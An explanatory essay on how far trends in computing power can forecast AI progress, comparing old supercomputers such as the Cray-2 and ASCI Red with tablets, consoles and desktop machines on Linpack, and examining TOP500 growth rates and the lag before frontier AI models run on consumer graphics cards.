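# Extrapolating computing power: what comparisons with old supercomputers and exponential trends can and cannot forecast

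## The argument from exponential growth, and the terms it uses

Writers often illustrate the growth of computing power by comparing old supercomputers with present-day consumer devices. They usually choose the Cray-2, the fastest computer in the world in 1985, which weighed over 5,500 pounds and ran at 1.9 billion arithmetic operations per second. BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* uses an outside estimate of about 2,073 billion operations per second for the iPhone 17, which makes the phone more than a thousand times faster. Adobe's earlier *Fast-forward* (2022) puts the iPhone 12 at 11 trillion operations per second, some 5,000 times the Cray-2, and links the growth to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. According to the University of Tennessee's *Small and Powerful*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra found in tests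 that the iPad 2 of 2011 would match a Cray-2 with four processors.

A forecast often follows. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, the reasoning runs, so it will go on growing, so machines will come to do far more than they do now, so society will change profoundly. Written out, this is a chain of four links:

1. The growth is real and the figures behind it compare like with like.
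2. The growth will continue, at roughly the same rate, for as long as the forecast needs.
3. More computing yields more capability: machines with more of it do things that people want done and that earlier machines could not do.
4. More capability transforms the world.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to artificial intelligence, gives a current version of the middle two. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), training AI systems with more computing, power and data has consistently improved their performance, and the growth in those inputs appears set to continue through 2030.

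Any link in the argument can hold while the next one fails. A link can also hold in part, since growth slower than the forecaster assumed may only postpone the conclusion. Eight cases each test one or more of the links. Device comparisons and the TOP500 list of supercomputers mostly test the first link, Moore's law and the record of other technologies, such as aircraft speed, mostly test the second, and weather forecasting mostly tests the third. The remaining three each test several links: the dates that Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec gave for computers equal to the human brain, the "biological anchors" model, which uses biology to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need, and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

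### Operations per second, and the size of the numbers

A computer's arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number is the machine's form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. An operation is one addition or multiplication. For instance, multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers and adding a third table to the result takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. The prefixes go up in thousands: mega (million), giga (billion), tera (trillion), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

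FLOP without the "/s" is a number of operations, not a speed. A Cray-2 running for a day at 1.9 gigaFLOP/s performs about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP. BGR's iPhone would perform the same number in 79 seconds, if both speed figures refer to the same kind of operation.

That proviso matters because operations differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A 64-bit number (FP64) carries about 16 decimal digits, and a 32-bit number (FP32) about 7. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A 4-bit format (FP4) has only 16 possible bit patterns. Rounding errors can accumulate and spoil a long physical simulation, but much of the arithmetic in neural networks tolerates them.

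Halving the bits per number usually doubles a GPU's speed, according to a rule of thumb that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) give in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that do many calculations at once, and AI training runs mainly on them. A trend line that starts in one number format and ends in a shorter one therefore combines the gain from using fewer bits with other progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress, for switching from FP16 (16-bit) to FP4 (4-bit) along the way. They estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they think it implausible that formats could keep getting shorter.

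Precision also affects comparisons between old and new computers. *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* lists the same Intel Core i5 processor as 602 times as fast as a Cray 1 in single precision (32 bits) and 433 times as fast in double precision (64 bits), which is closer to the long numbers that supercomputers worked with. The two phone figures above are given without a precision. Adobe's figure for the iPhone 12 is five times BGR's figure for the much newer iPhone 17, so the two are very unlikely to be measures of the same thing.

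### Peak speed, measured speed and Linpack

A manufacturer can calculate a machine's theoretical peak by multiplying the number of operations its arithmetic units can complete per clock tick by the number of ticks per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2 processor that ticks 1.5 billion times a second and completes 4 operations per tick, for a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s. No program can exceed this figure, and most fall well short of it because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data from memory or other processors.

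Measured speed comes from timing a program. The standard program for supercomputers is Linpack, which solves a dense system of linear equations, such as x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. "Dense" means that practically every unknown appears in every equation. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the prescribed method takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. A system of 1,000 equations needs about 667 million operations, and a computer that solves it in one second scores 0.67 gigaFLOP/s. HPL, the version for large machines, lets the operator choose n. TOP500 has used it since 1993 to rank the world's 500 fastest listed computers by their FP64 performance.

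The score is the number of operations given by the formula, divided by the time taken, and nobody counts the operations actually performed. The rules therefore forbid faster methods such as Strassen's, which reach the answer with fewer operations, so a machine using them would be scored for work it never did. As Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) point out in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, this means the list cannot register improvements in algorithms. When better mathematics gets a user an answer sooner, FLOP/s don't measure that gain.

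Speed figures for a single computer can differ widely, as the Chinese machine LineShine shows. It took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 and still held it in November (TOP500, 2026). The speeds below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Speed of LineShine | ExaFLOP/s | Share of FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, FP64 | 2.736 | 100% |
| HPL (Linpack), FP64 | 2.198 | 80% |
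| HPL-MxP, which allows shorter numbers | 7.92 | 289% |
| HPCG, closer to data-heavy applications | 0.022 | 0.8% |

The peak corresponds to 13.79 million processor cores, each running at 1.55 billion cycles per second and completing 128 operations per cycle. The mixed-precision score can exceed this peak because the peak applies only to FP64. HPCG spends much of its time moving data, which Linpack hardly tests, and the machine runs it at a hundredth of its Linpack speed. All four numbers are correct, but a comparison between an old machine and a new one is misleading unless it uses the same kind of number for both.

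### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With g for the yearly growth factor and t for the number of years,

value = start × g^t.

A growth factor g of 2 means doubling every year, and "growth of 49 percent a year" means g = 1.49. The doubling time T is the number of years after which g^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln g and g = 2^(1/T). Doubling every two years corresponds to a g of about 1.41, and doubling every eighteen months to about 1.59.

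Taking the logarithm of the growth formula itself gives

log(value) = log(start) + t × log(g),

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log(g). For this reason charts of computing power nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate as a bend. Researchers estimate g by fitting such a line to the data.

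A logarithmic axis compresses differences that are large in practice. If two machines start at equal speed and their successors get faster by factors of 1.9 and 1.5 a year, the doubling times are 1.08 and 1.71 years. After 11 years, speed has grown about 1,165-fold in the first line and about 86-fold in the second. The first line is then more than thirteen times as fast as the second, yet on a chart that covers eight powers of ten the gap takes up only about a seventh of the height. These growth factors are close to those Strohmaier and colleagues found for the TOP500, where speeds grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and the speed of the last machine on the list grew by 1.55 a year afterwards. They summarize the change as a drop from a thousandfold gain per 11 years to a roughly hundredfold one.

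Uncertainty about g compounds in the same way. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* fits a growth rate of 49 percent a year to the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent. Over ten years, the low end gives a 22-fold gain and the high end a 159-fold gain. Both figures assume a constant growth rate, but in these data performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Forecasts over longer periods are also uncertain because an exponential looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. According to an entry on technological forecasting at the online forum LessWrong, every real exponential stops at some point.

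### Four things that "computing power" can mean

Even a well-fitted line shows only how the quantity on its axis has changed, and writers use "computing power" for at least four quantities.

Moore's law in the narrow sense describes growth in the number of components per chip, not in speed. Sources differ on the rate. LessWrong gives the common version, a doubling every two years, while Strohmaier and colleagues use a factor of 1.59 a year, which is a doubling every eighteen months. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 32-fold increase and the second a 103-fold increase.

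A chip's speed also depends on how designers use its components. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the peak speeds of 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years, helped by special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. FP64 speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double, depending on how many FP64 units a chip had. The rates differed within the same product line over the same years because NVIDIA used its chip area for the arithmetic that AI customers wanted.

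Speed per dollar, or price-performance, divides the speed by what the hardware costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, reports theoretical peak FP32 speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. When chips become dearer, this quantity grows more slowly than speed per chip. NVIDIA's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016, by Epoch AI's estimate, but costs about 5.5 times as much, so that a dollar buys about 37 times more. (Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the bit width of its numbers to put different precisions on one scale.)

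The speed of the largest machine can grow faster than all of these, because its owner can buy more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the leading AI machines became 2.5 times faster each year at 16-bit precision, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and their power needs 2.0-fold. Speed per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9). On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the growth in speed came from larger budgets.

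| Quantity | Series | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Moore's law, two-year version | 1.41 | 2.0 years | 32-fold |
| Speed per chip | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, FP32 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.51 | 1.7 years | 63-fold |
| Speed per dollar | The same GPUs, FP32 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.31 | 2.5 years | 15-fold |
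| Speed of the largest machine | First on the TOP500, 1993–2014, FP64 (Strohmaier and colleagues) | 1.89 | 1.1 years | 580-fold |
| Speed of the largest machine | Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2.5 | 9 months | 9,500-fold |

The rows cover different periods, so their rates cannot be ranked directly, but they do show the error that comes from applying one row's rate to another. The third row applies to a buyer with a fixed budget. A forecast for that buyer that uses the last row's rate is wrong by a factor of more than 600 within ten years. Comparing a phone with a Cray-2 also mixes rows, because it sets a single cheap device against the largest machine of its day, and the computing power of these two kinds of machine grows at different speeds and for different reasons.

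### What counts as transformative

In the last link, "transformative technology" means technology that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In AI forecasting, the word goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the coming of agriculture or industry. The standard is higher than it sounds. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" has made the phrase seem ordinary.

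Since this first definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which any of three developments would satisfy. AI systems could become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. They could become able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers. Or a technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition. None of these developments requires a machine that matches people at everything, so the term is mostly less demanding than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

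The first definition concerns what happens to the world, while the first two parts of the second concern what the systems can do. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. That inference is the fourth link of the argument, and it is a claim about economies and institutions more than about computers.

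He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He based this forecast mainly on detailed discussions with a few AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems, not on the first three links. He thought that extrapolating from trends, including attempts to date when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a brain, gave him "little to go on".

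## Tablets, consoles and desktop machines set beside old supercomputers

The lag between a supercomputer and a consumer device is the number of years between the supercomputer reaching a given speed and the device reaching the same speed on the same measure. Most popular comparisons use different measures for the two machines. Among the few exceptions are Linpack comparisons in which an iPad and a Mac mini matched supercomputers 26 and 28 years older, respectively.

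### The iPad 2 and the Cray-2

In 2011 Jack Dongarra, who had been compiling Linpack results since the 1980s, had his research group run the benchmark on an iPad 2. According to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011), the group had so far used only one of the tablet's two processor cores, and had found the tablet about ten times as fast as the first iPad. Dongarra estimated that it would reach between 1.5 and 1.65 gigaFLOP/s when testing was finished, which would have kept it on the list of the world's fastest computers through 1994.

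*Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists three speeds for the four-processor Cray-2 that could be used in this comparison.

| Cray-2 with four processors | Million FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 100 equations, standard program left unchanged | 62 |
| 1,000 equations, any program allowed | 1,406 |
| Theoretical peak | 1,951 |

The 1.9 gigaFLOP/s that popular articles give for the Cray-2 is its theoretical peak. The iPad estimate should be compared with the Cray-2's 1,406 megaFLOP/s, because both figures assume a program written to get the most out of the hardware. Comparing it with the 62 megaFLOP/s figure would make the iPad look about 25 times as fast as the Cray-2.

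The tablet needed a good deal of such tuning. Dongarra and Luszczek (2012), in *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*, report that Apple's library of mathematical routines did not work on the tablet's operating system and that the usual free alternative was not available for it. So they wrote their own routines, using a Python program to generate low-level instructions for the chip. They also timed memory accesses to work out hardware details they knew only roughly. To keep both cores busy, they split the table of coefficients into left and right parts, processed the left, used the result to update the right, and then processed the right. They applied the same procedure within each part. The routines used 64-bit numbers, as the Cray did. Dongarra and Luszczek's slides list the ARM Cortex-A9, the processor design in the iPad 2, at 2 gigaFLOP/s. This is presumably a theoretical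 peak, in which case the two machines also match on peak speed.

The claim holds up, except that the tablet matched a Cray-2 with four processors, while the University of Tennessee described the world's fastest computer of 1985 as a Cray-2 with eight. In Dongarra's table, an eight-processor machine of the Cray-2 family reaches 2,171 million FLOP/s, between a third and a half more than the estimate for the iPad. The iPad's lag behind the four-processor version is 26 years.

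### A Mac mini among the leaders of the 1990s

*Top500 Benchmark* (geerlingguy, 2022) gives Linpack results from Jeff Geerling, who tests small computers. All of them are for HPL in FP64, so they can be compared with the old TOP500 lists. The Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a bare circuit board, reaches 0.37 gigaFLOP/s, about a quarter of the Cray-2's measured speed. A Raspberry Pi 5 reaches 35 gigaFLOP/s, 25 times the Cray-2's speed. The M4 Mac mini, a small desktop computer, reached 299.93 gigaFLOP/s while the whole machine drew 39.6 watts. Geerling's first run, described in *M4 Mac mini's efficiency is incredible* (2024), reached 283 gigaFLOP/s at 42 watts with a fast network cable plugged in.

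The fastest machine on the November 1995 list ran at 170.4 gigaFLOP/s, and the fastest a year later ran at 368.2, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. If the record rose steadily in between, it passed 300 in about August 1996. Geerling bought his Mac mini in November 2024, so the lag is a little over 28 years.

Two lags of 26 and 28 years suggest a rule of thumb: whatever the fastest computer does now, a cheap one will do in a little under three decades. The rule would be sound only if consumer devices and supercomputers grew at the same rate. Suppose consumer devices get faster by a factor g_c each year, while supercomputers, in the period being matched, got faster by a factor g_s. A year's progress in consumer devices then covers a stretch that supercomputers covered in ln(g_c)/ln(g_s) years. The calendar has meanwhile moved on by one year, so

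change in the lag per year = 1 − ln(g_c)/ln(g_s).

The Mac mini is roughly 190 times as fast as the iPad 2, released thirteen and a half years earlier, which gives an annual growth factor g_c of about 1.48. For the TOP500 leaders of 1993 to 2014, g_s was 1.89. At these rates, the lag of consumer machines behind supercomputers grows by about 0.4 years every year. LineShine, the leader of 2026, is 7.3 million times as fast as the Mac mini on Linpack. A desktop machine would match it in 2054 if the lag stayed at 28 years, but not until about 2065 at a growth factor of 1.48. Even 2065 is probably too early, because the step from a battery-powered tablet to a desktop computer inflates the growth rate. The 2065 estimate also assumes forty more years of growth at that rate, which is the second link of the argument and needs separate evidence.

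### One small box and three dates

Nvidia sells its GB10 chip in a small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, and Dell sells the chip in a similar machine. Nvidia advertises a petaflop of AI performance for the GB10. Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2008, was the first machine to sustain a petaFLOP/s on Linpack, so a reader of the advertisement might conclude that the supercomputer of 2008 now fits on a desk.

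The petaflop figure, however, is for 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) and assumes sparsity. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, that the computer multiplies by its inputs. Developers can often set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero without much loss of quality. The chip then skips the multiplications by zero, but the manufacturer still counts them, which doubles the stated speed. Without sparsity, the peak would be half a petaFLOP/s, still in FP4.

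Geerling (2025), in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, ran HPL on the main processor of Dell's version and measured about 675 gigaFLOP/s in FP64. The graphics part of the chip, which accounts for the petaflop, is no faster at this precision. In *DGX Spark FP64 performance?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user had hoped for 15.5 teraFLOP/s in FP64, a figure from a hardware database, but another owner had measured 0.48 teraFLOP/s in FP64 and more than 30 in FP32. A reply in Nvidia's name said that the database was wrong, that the company had never claimed an FP64 figure, and that FP64 work should not be a target use for the machine.

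| GB10, by measure | TeraFLOP/s | Leader of the list at about that speed | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity, advertised | 1,000 | Roadrunner, 2008 | 17 years |
| FP32, graphics part, forum user | 30 to 40 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 23 years |
| FP64 Linpack, main processor, Geerling | 0.675 | Between the leaders of late 1996 and late 1997 | About 29 years |
| FP64, graphics part, forum user | 0.48 | Between the leaders of late 1996 and late 1997 | About 29 years |

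Only the third row gives a true lag, because the old machines also ran Linpack in FP64. At 675 gigaFLOP/s, the box would have led the list of November 1996 (368 gigaFLOP/s) but not that of November 1997 (1,338 gigaFLOP/s). Even the sum of the two FP64 figures would have fallen short of the 1997 leader. The advertised figure places the box about twelve years later in the history of supercomputing than the measured one does, entirely because of the difference in unit.

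The number that matters to a buyer depends on the work. Los Alamos used Roadrunner to model the decay of the American nuclear arsenal, which nobody could do in FP4, with only 16 possible values per number. Geerling used the Dell box partly to run language models, which still work with short number formats, and on a small model it produced nearly 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second. For that job, the FP4 figure is more useful to a buyer than the FP64 figure. But there is no 2008 figure to compare it with, because nobody ranked supercomputers by FP4 then.

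### The PlayStation 3 and ASCI Red

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee popularized one such comparison in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). By their account, the American supercomputer ASCI Red reached 1.8 teraflops in 1997, and Sony's PlayStation 3, a games console, matched it nine years later.

ASCI Red was the first computer to pass one teraFLOP/s. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* gives its original rating as 1.6 teraflops, and 3.1 after a later chip upgrade. It scored 1.338 teraflops on the Linpack benchmark in November 1997. The book's figure of 1.8 teraflops is therefore probably a theoretical peak, but it is for 64-bit arithmetic and is within a factor of 1.4 of the Linpack score.

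The console's 1.8 teraflops is a different kind of figure because most of it must be graphics arithmetic. The PlayStation 3 had two chips that did arithmetic: the Cell, a processor that Sony, IBM and Toshiba developed together, and a graphics chip from Nvidia. The Cell cannot have supplied much of the total. According to Sebastian Moss's *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, the US Air Force rated a cluster of 1,760 consoles at 500 teraflops, which is at most 0.28 teraflops per console. Sony's 2005 announcement credited the graphics chip with 1.8 teraflops and the whole console with 2. Graphics chips of that generation used numbers of 32 bits or fewer and had no FP64 arithmetic.

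Roadrunner's Linpack result gives an upper limit for the PlayStation 3's FP64 speed, because the supercomputer ran mainly on a later version of the console's Cell chip. Roadrunner reached 1.0 petaFLOP/s with 12,960 of these chips, which is 77 gigaFLOP/s per Cell if its other processors contributed nothing. Eight small coprocessors do most of a Cell's arithmetic, but two were unavailable in the PlayStation 3, according to Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues in *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing*. The remaining six would reach at most three quarters of 77, or 58 gigaFLOP/s. The console's true speed was lower, because IBM had greatly improved the chip's FP64 arithmetic before it built Roadrunner.

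So the PlayStation 3 had at best a twenty-third of ASCI Red's speed on the kind of arithmetic Sandia had bought the machine to do. It should be matched with a supercomputer no later than the leader of the first TOP500 list, which ran at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993. That makes the lag at least 13 years instead of nine. This is still much shorter than the iPad's 26 years, as expected for a console that drew about 100 watts from the wall. The lag depends on the class of device, so a tablet and a console of about the same age can give very different results.

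### Three answers about the iPhone

The confusion is worse with phones. BGR said the iPhone 17 was about a thousand times as fast as the Cray-2, while Adobe had said a phone five years older was 5,000 times as fast. When the technology site Hackaday covered BGR's article, it reported that the iPhone 17 had only slightly more than the Cray's 1.9 gigaflops. Commenters pointed out that Hackaday's writer had mixed up the units.

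The large figures probably describe different parts of the phone. A Hackaday reader noted that the iPhone's graphics processor can do around 2,000 gigaflops, which fits BGR's figure of 2,073. Graphics figures normally refer to 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP32). Adobe's 11 trillion operations per second is the figure Apple published for the iPhone 12's neural engine, a circuit that does only neural-network arithmetic, in low-precision number formats. Neither figure is comparable with the Cray's peak, which is for 64-bit arithmetic.

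Geerling's list is a better starting point for a guess. The M2 MacBook Air, a fanless laptop whose chip comes from the same family as those in Apple's phones, ran HPL at 105 gigaFLOP/s, about 74 times the measured speed of the Cray-2. A recent iPhone probably runs at a similar speed, at least until it heats up. That would make it several dozen times as fast as a machine that weighed more than two tonnes, which is still remarkable but far less than 5,000 times.

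### What a Linpack match leaves out

Dongarra warned in 1993 against using his figures to judge a computer's overall performance, because they covered only one kind of problem. He also told readers not to take the tables "too seriously". The warning matters more when the computers being compared come from different decades, because some parts of computers have improved faster than others.

A newer machine can have less memory than an old supercomputer. The Cray-2 had 128 banks of memory with two million 64-bit words each, or about 2 gigabytes, according to a technical description quoted by a Hackaday commenter who reports having worked at Cray. The PlayStation 3, released two decades later, had 256 megabytes of main memory, an eighth as much. An airflow simulation that filled the Cray-2's memory would not have fitted into the console's, however fast the console's chips were.

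The speed of the memory matters as much as its size. According to the same description, each of the Cray-2's processors could read or write one word and complete up to two operations per clock cycle. The four together moved 64 gigabits, or 8 gigabytes, per second. To keep the same ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic at 300 gigaFLOP/s, a Mac mini would have to move about 1,200 gigabytes per second, and Apple specifies 120 for the M4 chip. The Mac mini is 213 times as fast as the Cray-2 on Linpack, but it would be nearer 15 times as fast on a program that mostly fetches numbers from main memory and does little with each. Linpack results don't reflect this limit because well-written versions reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. Strohmaier and colleagues call the benchmark "very insensitive" to memory performance.

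Comparisons of AI hardware have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index from November 2026 that rates machines on how well they run finished AI models (inference), using their memory and the links between their chips as well as FLOP/s. On this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s understated the improvement in this case, so comparisons based on it can err in either direction.

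A supercomputer also has to make thousands of processors work together for days. ASCI Red had about 10,000, and its designers expected hardware problems to interrupt it every 27 hours on average, but it ran for several hundred hours between interruptions. A phone cannot hold its top speed for long. Another Hackaday commenter guesses that an iPhone's chip draws about 10 watts in bursts and then settles at around 4. A single console or tablet can run Linpack without a network, but combining many of them requires one, and the PlayStation 3 had only an ordinary gigabit connection. Geerling estimates that adding the GB10 box's fast network ports to another computer would cost about $1,500.

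The machines also differed in their software. The Cray-2 ran a version of Unix, and its owners could run whatever programs they liked. Dongarra and Luszczek had to work around the limits of a development kit that Apple had designed for mobile apps. Sony did let people install Linux on the PlayStation 3, but *A Rough Guide to Scientific Computing On the Playstation 3*, by Buttari, Luszczek and colleagues, called scientific computing on it "a bumpy ride", because the tools for programming such chips were in their infancy and only hand-written code made full use of them. Most scientists therefore could not use the speed these machines offered. This bears on the third link of the argument as well as the first, because the extra computing yielded more capability only for those who were able to rewrite their programs.

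### What did fall: electricity and price

People who make these comparisons usually want to show that computing now takes vastly less money, space and power. They are right, and fair comparisons are enough to show it.

BGR puts the Cray-2's power consumption at 150 to 200 kilowatts, so at its measured Linpack speed it delivered between 7,000 and 9,400 FLOP/s per watt. Geerling's Mac mini delivers 7.57 billion FLOP/s per watt, which is 800,000 to 1.1 million times as much. Over 39 years, that corresponds to a doubling about every two years. Five Mac minis, drawing about 200 watts in total, would exceed ASCI Red's 1997 Linpack score, ignoring the losses from linking them.

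Running costs also led Sandia to switch off ASCI Red in 2006, when it was still reliable and among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The researcher who had kept it running until 2002 said that newer technology gave more for the money and that the old machine cost too much in space, power and cooling. ASCI Red shared its building with a newer machine that ran at about 60 teraflops.

Some scientists did use cheap consumer hardware for research. Gaurav Khanna, an astrophysicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, needed to simulate black holes and had little funding. Moss reports that Khanna got eight PlayStation 3s from Sony, linked them together and later doubled their number. Khanna estimated that one $400 console did the work of 16 to 32 processor cores in servers that cost several thousand dollars, and it drew about 100 watts, compared with a kilowatt for such a server.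 The project produced about 20 papers. The Air Force's cluster of 1,760 consoles cost $2 million, which its director put at 5 to 10 percent of the price of an equivalent conventional system.

These savings held for programs that suited the Cell chip and needed little memory, and they didn't include the cost of a space that could power and cool the consoles. Khanna took 400 old consoles that the Air Force offered him, then found that renovating a laboratory to power and cool them would cost more than $500,000. He put them in a refrigerated shipping container instead, for $30,000.

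Price comparisons depend on the unit just as speed comparisons do. Roadrunner cost about $100 million and ran Linpack at one petaFLOP/s, or $100 per gigaFLOP/s. The Dell box costs $4,000 and runs at 675 gigaFLOP/s, or about $6 per gigaFLOP/s. FP64 speed per dollar has therefore risen about 17-fold in 17 years, before inflation, or by a factor of 1.18 a year. Using the advertised petaFLOP/s instead of the measured speed raises the gain to 25,000-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year. Neither rate is quite fair, because Roadrunner's price covered a whole installation and most of what a buyer of the Dell box pays for is of no use in FP64. But a forecaster who applies the higher rate to scientific computing will be wrong by a factor of about 70 within ten years.

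### Frontier AI models on one graphics card

With AI, a different kind of lag has become important, the time it takes for models that run on a consumer's own machine to match the capability of the world's best models. This lag is far shorter than 28 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

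The estimate is based on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download and run. Epoch AI compared those that fit on one card with earlier frontier models on four measures. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are sets of difficult exam questions, an index from the firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests, and LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. According to Epoch AI, the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

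Newer figures mostly concern open-weight models of any size, many of which are too large for a consumer's card. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months. Running such a model on a single card takes longer. Osman (2026), a practitioner, expects in *The Desktop Frontier* that an RTX 5090 will run the equivalent of GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 is about four months behind the closed frontier, the total lag is 22 months, nearly double the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate. But this is one person's projection, and "equivalent" is a loose term. A lag of between half a year and two years seems a fair reading of the evidence.

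The lag is short even though the graphics card is still far less powerful than the data centre. Training a large model can take 10^25 operations or more. At a full petaFLOP/s, the speed Nvidia advertises for the GB10 in FP4, 10^25 operations would take about 317 years. The card's owner only downloads and runs a model that a company has already trained on a very large machine. Linpack doesn't allow the work to be split this way, because the machine that gets the score has to do the whole calculation.

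The two lags also differ in what they hold fixed. To match an old supercomputer on Linpack, a device must perform as many operations per second using the prescribed method, whereas a new AI model can match an old one's score by any method. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, better software alone makes up for a 36-fold difference in training compute in two years. Hardware whose speed per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI fitted to recent AI chips, would take nine years to do the same. Developers can also train small models on the answers of large ones, which saves them some of the original developer's work.

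Prices show the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (2025) assembles what it describes as the largest dataset so far of the cost of running AI benchmarks, and finds that the price of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper attributes the fall to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. If hardware contributed its 49 percent a year, it would account for between a sixth and a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

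A forecaster who used the old supercomputer comparisons to predict when ordinary people would have today's best AI at home would therefore give a date decades too late. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any capability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulation. That prediction depends on companies' decisions as well as on technology. If the developers of the best open models stopped publishing their weights, the lag would start to grow by a year every year, however fast graphics cards became.

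## The TOP500 list from 1993 to 2026

The lag between a Cray-2 and a tablet is calculated from two measurements, which cannot show whether growth was steady in between. The TOP500 list provides many more measurements. Every edition ranks 500 machines by the same test, Linpack in FP64, and the 68th came out on 16 November 2026. If forecasters can extrapolate any trend in computing, they should be able to extrapolate this one.

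### Why the list makes good trend data

In the 1980s Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim opened a yearly conference with statistics on the world's supercomputers. At first he counted the machines of a few specialized manufacturers. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, this count lost its meaning around 1990, when smaller machines of the same type and computers with many parallel processors came on the market. Any fixed definition of a supercomputer would also have become outdated within years. After two years of trying alternatives, Meuer and Erich Strohmaier decided to list the 500 fastest machines rather than set a minimum speed. They published the list in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference and repeated it in November out of curiosity. Comparing the two editions proved so useful that they kept publishing the list every June and November.

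The TOP500's founders accepted only measured speeds, because manufacturers' estimates were often far too high and were sometimes for machines that did not work or did not exist. They chose the Linpack benchmark largely because it had the most results. The main alternative, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, resembled real programs more closely but had results for at most 40 percent of the machines.

Strohmaier and colleagues checked the Linpack trend against the Gordon Bell Prize, which goes each year to a scientific program that runs outstandingly well on a large computer. Between 1993 and 2014, the speed of the winning programs grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, while the Linpack speed of the top-ranked machine grew by a factor of 1.89. The winners ran at about half the top machine's Linpack speed on average, and this share changed little. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore expected that using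 another benchmark would hardly change the trends.

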